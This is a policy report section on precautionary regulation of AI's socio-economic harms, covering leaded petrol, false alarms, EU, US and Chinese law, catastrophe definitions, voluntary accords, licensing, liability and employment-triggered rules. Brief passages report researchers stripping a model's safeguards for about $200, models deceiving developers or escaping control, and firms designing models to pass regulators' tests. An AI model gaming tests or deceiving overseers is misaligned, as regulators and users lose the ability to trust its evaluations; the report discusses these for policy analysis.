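Delaying regulation can also do harm, as it did with leaded petrol, a case in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run better. The next year, several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison everyone else. In 1926, an official committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. Industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

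The US government started to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s. In 1985, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would cost refiners about $600 million in the following year and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure, which was the least certain part of the estimate. Without them, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, roughly three times the cost.

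The damage to people already exposed was permanent. Researchers estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person.

Like many feared harms from AI, the harm from leaded petrol was gradual and fell mostly on people who had no part in the decision to use it. But lead was a known poison, and refiners could make petrol without it at modest cost. Keeping AI out of hospitals would mean giving up much more. The example therefore best supports precautions where the risky technology has a cheap substitute, such as requiring a lender to use a simpler program whose decisions staff can check.

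### How often precaution has been mistaken

A history of late warnings leaves out the warnings that turned out to be wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the Environment Agency's report, Hansen and Tickner looked for these among 88 cases in which someone had alleged that regulators overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

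Only four of the 88 met both conditions:

- American plans to plant extra maize in 1971, because officials wrongly expected a crop disease to return;
- a 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu;
- a 1977 decision to require warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and the evidence was still uncertain in another third. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

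Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics often call a precaution mistaken without good evidence, but not that only 4 or 5 percent of precautions are mistakes, because the 88 cases came mostly from a few critics' lists rather than a random sample of regulations. Of the cases that were either real risks or confirmed false alarms, about one in eight was a false alarm. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes rules that cost far too much to reduce a real but small risk, though such rules are one of the main complaints about regulation.

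Mistaken bans are also harder to discover than mistaken permissions. When a regulator allows a dangerous product, people get hurt and researchers can study the harm, but nobody uses a safe product that has been banned, so evidence of its safety may never appear. This problem would be especially serious for AI harms that people can discover only through use.

A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. In 1976, the American government set aside $135 million for vaccine against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Earlier flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have prevented all the damage from a similar pandemic, the money was worth spending as long as the chance of one was above roughly 2 to 3.5 percent. Officials had reasons to think it was higher, including the virus's similarity to the one that killed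 tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

However, this calculation leaves out the vaccination campaign's side effects, which included some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others feared that distributing it would then take too long, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before large outbreaks began. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. Preparing a stockpile would have cost nearly as much but would have spared those people the side effects.

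## Which socio-economic harms do AI rules cover, and by what means?

A government that wants to take precautions against AI can regulate the models themselves or how firms and public bodies use them.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from design and training to release. They argue that many risks are inherent in AI and so appear wherever people use it. A separate law for each risk, in their view, would be slow to pass and would leave gaps. Developers also lose control of a general-purpose model once other people can modify it. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train.

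Under this proposal, a company would need a licence before it developed a new system or used AI in a new context. Arbel and his co-authors prefer advance approval because courts are slow, harms are often hard to trace to one wrongdoer, and some mistakes happen during training. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed a model's goal, so the model learned to write the explicit text that human raters had marked lowest. The staff were asleep and didn't notice the error until training had finished.

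Inspecting models is a sensible way to catch errors in them, but a regulator would learn little about unemployment from it. Arbel and colleagues count job loss among AI's inherent risks because advanced AI can do many kinds of mental work, but the number of people who lose work also depends on what employers do. Their proposal also relies partly on the worst-case rule, which works badly when precaution means giving up large benefits. They reply that a licence is not a ban and that future generations can always speed up development, but speeding up later would not help patients who need a treatment now.

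Howell takes the opposite position in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Precautionary rules for AI are modelled on medicine approval, with tests before sale and monitoring afterwards. Howell thinks this approach suited older AI models better than it suits language models, and would instead regulate specific applications case by case. A health regulator can specify what a diagnostic program must get right, but nobody can list everything people might do with a chatbot.

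When regulators regulate each use of AI separately, nobody adds up the effects. One regulator could approve accurate and fair software for call centres, another for insurance claims and a third for bookkeeping, and none would be responsible for the total number of clerks who lost their jobs.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Arbel and colleagues accept that rules for particular uses are often appropriate. But many of the socio-economic harms depend on how many firms adopt AI and how fast, which neither a model licence nor a rule for one use normally limits.

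### What the law covers in December 2026

**The European Union** regulates AI models and their uses, mostly before harm occurs. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned a few uses, including manipulation that causes significant harm and most emotion recognition at work. The Act also classes some programs as "high-risk", including those for hiring, credit scoring and influencing how people vote. Suppliers of high-risk programs will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

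Under the EU AI Act, suppliers will have to check recruitment software for bias, and employers will have to tell workers' representatives before using it. The Act does not limit how many people an employer may replace with AI.

**The United States** has no general federal law on AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models before release (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order followed reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Campaigners asked the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the framework stays secret, outsiders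 cannot check whether the reviews consider anything beyond security.

Congress has several proposals before it. One discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. New York also asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, though few have said it did. California also passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck them down in 2025, one of them on free-speech grounds.

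**China** requires a security assessment before the public release of AI services that could influence public opinion. This requirement protects the government from its critics more than it protects citizens from manipulation, so it could add to the political harm that Acemoglu fears. Chinese labour law gives workers some protection after AI has displaced them. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a map-data worker after moving to AI. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not the kind of unforeseeable change that permits dismissal.

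The table includes general laws as well as AI laws, because general laws do most of the work.

| Harm | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Employers must consult workers before mass layoffs | Large employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Employers must consult before mass layoffs; workers can challenge dismissals afterwards |
| Market concentration | Special duties for the largest platforms; merger review; competition law after harm | Merger review; competition law after harm | Merger review; competition law after harm |
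| Financial instability | Advance controls on trading algorithms; supervision of critical technology suppliers | Advance controls on brokers' automated orders | Traders must register programs before using them |
| Political manipulation | Some bans in force; duties for election-influencing AI from December 2027 | A few state laws, vulnerable in court | Assessment before release, in the government's interest |

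Only the last row depends mainly on rules written for AI or online content. The layoff rules give workers time and sometimes a chance to be heard, but they do not make an employer pay for the wider harm. The financial controls can stop a faulty trading program, but they do little when many programs that work correctly sell at the same time.

In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm (2026) considers general law a good reason to delay new AI rules. Judges already apply it to AI and develop it by deciding real disputes. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Chisholm would accept a rule made in advance if lawmakers named the danger, showed why current law falls short and designed a remedy to fit.

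This test is fair, and job loss meets its first two parts. A worker whose employer lawfully replaces them with software usually has no legal claim, so judges get few cases to learn from. The third part, finding a suitable remedy, is much harder.

Existing consumer protection law can also reach AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible breaches of this law. By statute, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury need only be likely, the commission can act before it happens. But the test covers only harm to people as consumers, so it does not cover a bookkeeper's loss of a job to AI.

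### How laws define a catastrophe

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three concern stolen or altered models, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", and its scope depends on how lawmakers define that phrase.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

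The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" from the most capable general-purpose models. However, the code of practice that guides companies lists only four risks they must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It mentions economic security and concentration of power only as further examples to consider.

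| Event | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model carries out a cyberattack by itself and destroys $2 billion of data | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot covertly persuades millions of voters | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| Trading agents follow their instructions and wipe $1 trillion off share prices | No | Possibly |
| Firms replace two million workers within a year | No | Possibly, but not on the list of four |

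California's definition therefore leaves out almost all the socio-economic harms discussed in this report. It would cover an economic disaster only if it began with one of the listed incidents, such as an AI cyberattack on the payment system. The definition is still reasonable for its purpose, because developers can test for weapons risks before release but not for job losses. If the definition included unemployment, developers would probably just add a few vague paragraphs about it to their safety plans.

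Legislators can define economic catastrophe without counting deaths. The EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board describes systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could have serious consequences for the real economy. The board monitors the whole system for such threats, which no single bank could do.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill is narrower still. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The rule is formally ex ante because the court hearing comes before release, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, which is close to the opposite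 of precaution. It would also be useless against slow harms, because they become imminent only once they are well advanced.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

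The accord's controls cover threats such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, and are meant to stop models from hacking, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Wang and Wu of Boston University point out in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (2026) that the accord does not cover employment or income distribution. An auditor could therefore find that a company had kept all its promises even if its customers had laid off thousands of people.

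In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed "common limits" on AI capability (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Companies would not cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. If this is a natural logarithm, a model at that level typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about one half.

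Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token and the second splits it into two:

- First model: −ln(1/4) = 1.39 per token
- Second model: −ln(1/2) = 0.69 per token

The second model appears to have reached the limit even though it predicts the word no better. Measuring per word or per character would remove this difference, and Pachocki also allows for other measurements.

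Even a well-measured limit on AI capability would do little for workers directly, because it would restrict new models while employers could keep replacing people with the models they already have. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports common limits and names job loss as the most pressing danger for most families, but a capability limit does not control how fast firms adopt AI. Fauchet argues more convincingly that voluntary limits reward whichever company or country ignores them, so limits need to be global and verified.

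Competition law may also prevent companies from slowing down together. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies broke the law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed the same day.

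The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a binding deal existed, because publicly agreeing with an essay does not necessarily create one. But if they do, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe work.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and it may be sued if it agrees with them to slow down. A law that applied to all of them would avoid both problems, so voluntary precaution is a poor substitute for legislation.

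### Licensing, staged release and impact assessment

Licensing works best when an inspector can find the danger in the product itself. For example, a regulator could refuse a licence for facial recognition at protests without forecasting the economy. Licensing is a weak tool against job loss unless the regulator also limits the number of licences, as governments limit fishing by setting a total catch. Such a limit would require a unit of AI use to count, and it would protect existing licence holders from competitors.

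Regulators can also grant permits to products they should reject. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, cite Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft and diesel cars built to cheat emissions tests, all of which regulators had approved. An AI company has similar reasons to design a model to pass the test, whether or not the model is safe.

Staged release lets a regulator learn about an AI system's effects before everyone is exposed to it. Most proposals start with a small number of users, but starting with a few regions would better show the effects on jobs. If all the firms in two medium-sized cities adopted an AI bookkeeper, economists could compare wages there with wages in similar cities, whereas nobody would see the effect on wages if 1,000 firms scattered across a country adopted it. Staging would be easiest to enforce in courts, schools and benefit offices, where the government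 is the customer.

In an impact assessment, an organisation examines a system's likely effects before using it. The AI Act will require public bodies and some private firms to do this for high-risk systems, but the assessment covers fundamental rights, not employment. A single firm's assessment would reveal little about overall employment. But if 300 firms in a region each reported that AI would replace 40 people, a regulator could add up the reports and prepare for 12,000 job losses, even if it never blocked a system.

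### Liability and financial guarantees

A new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for a lost job or a lower wage.

Liability also fails when a company cannot pay. Voeneky and Schmidt would require the sellers of high-risk AI to put money into a fund before their products enter the market, much as banks must hold capital. An independent commission of experts would assess the risks and collect data on the products' effects.

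Suppose a start-up with €50 million sells a product that earns €5 million a year but has a 2 percent chance each year of doing €500 million of damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year, but the owners can lose only €50 million, so their expected loss is €1 million a year and they will sell the product. If they had to deposit €500 million first, their expected loss would be the full €10 million a year and they would not sell it.

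If the owners could have earned 2 percentage points more on the deposit elsewhere, it costs them another €10 million a year. A product that earned €15 million would then be unprofitable, even though its earnings exceeded the expected damage. The regulator therefore has to weigh the added protection of a larger guarantee against the loss of useful products. Insurance could reduce the cost if insurers were willing to cover a risk with so little history.

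A guarantee fund would help displaced workers only if the law gave them a claim on it. Wang and Wu suggest exploring a social security levy on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale, to pay for unemployment benefits, training and pensions. They would consider profits, value added and changes in the total wage bill, not just the number of AI agents, and would reward companies that found new work for their staff. They acknowledge that the idea needs more study and could discourage useful innovation.

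The United States already has something similar. Employers whose former workers claim more unemployment benefits usually pay a higher rate of unemployment insurance tax, whatever the reason for the layoffs. Extending this principle would avoid the question of whether AI caused a particular dismissal. But it would miss companies that reduce their staff by hiring fewer young people, which is how most of the change has happened so far.

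### A rule that takes effect when employment falls

Lawmakers could also agree now on a response that takes effect when an economic indicator reaches a set level. The United States already does this with unemployment benefits. One federal rule adds up to 13 weeks of benefits in a state when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above its average for the same period in the previous two years.

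A similar rule for AI might have two steps. The thresholds here are invented, to illustrate how such a rule would behave:

1. If the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work falls 1 percentage point below its recent peak, unemployment benefits last longer and more money goes to retraining.
2. If it falls 2 points, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown at least 5 percentage points less than total employment over two years, the government suspends tax breaks for investment in automation. Public bodies also stop introducing AI that replaces staff. Both measures expire after a year unless legislators renew them.

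The condition about exposed occupations is meant to distinguish the effects of AI from an ordinary recession. In April 2020, employment in this age group fell by about 11 points, but restaurants and shops lost far more jobs than offices did, so only the first step would have taken effect. Neither step would take effect on recent evidence. In the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only about 2 points less than total employment over three and a half years.

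The table shows two possible AI shocks, assuming that exposed occupations meet the second condition from the third quarter onwards. The United States has about 130 million people aged 25 to 54, so each percentage point represents about 1.3 million jobs.

| Quarter | Steady decline: points below peak | Steps in effect | Accelerating decline: points below peak | Steps in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
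| 1 | 0.4 | None | 0.2 | None |
| 2 | 0.8 | None | 0.6 | None |
| 3 | 1.2 | First | 1.4 | First |
| 4 | 1.6 | First | 3.0 | Both |
| 5 | 2.0 | Both | 6.2 | Both |

In the steady decline, the second step starts when 2.6 million fewer people are in work. If officials needed another quarter to carry it out, that number would grow to 3.1 million. This is a serious loss, but the response would still come early enough to affect most of a long transition.

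In the accelerating decline, the same delay would raise the loss from 3.9 million to about 8.1 million jobs. A fall of 6.2 points would be slightly worse than the one after 2007. The rule would be too slow to prevent the damage, but the first step would have given displaced workers an income without waiting for a new law.

A faster indicator would give earlier warning but more false alarms. For instance, the weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations might justify starting the first step early, because extra training does little harm if the alarm is false. The second step needs stronger evidence because it would make useful investment more expensive.

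Lending often grows unusually fast compared with the economy before a financial crisis. Under international guidelines, bank regulators therefore consider making banks hold more capital when this happens. They could treat borrowing by AI companies in a similar way.

Political harm is the least suited to a trigger, because a government that used AI to suppress its opponents would also control the agency that publishes the indicator and could repeal the rule.
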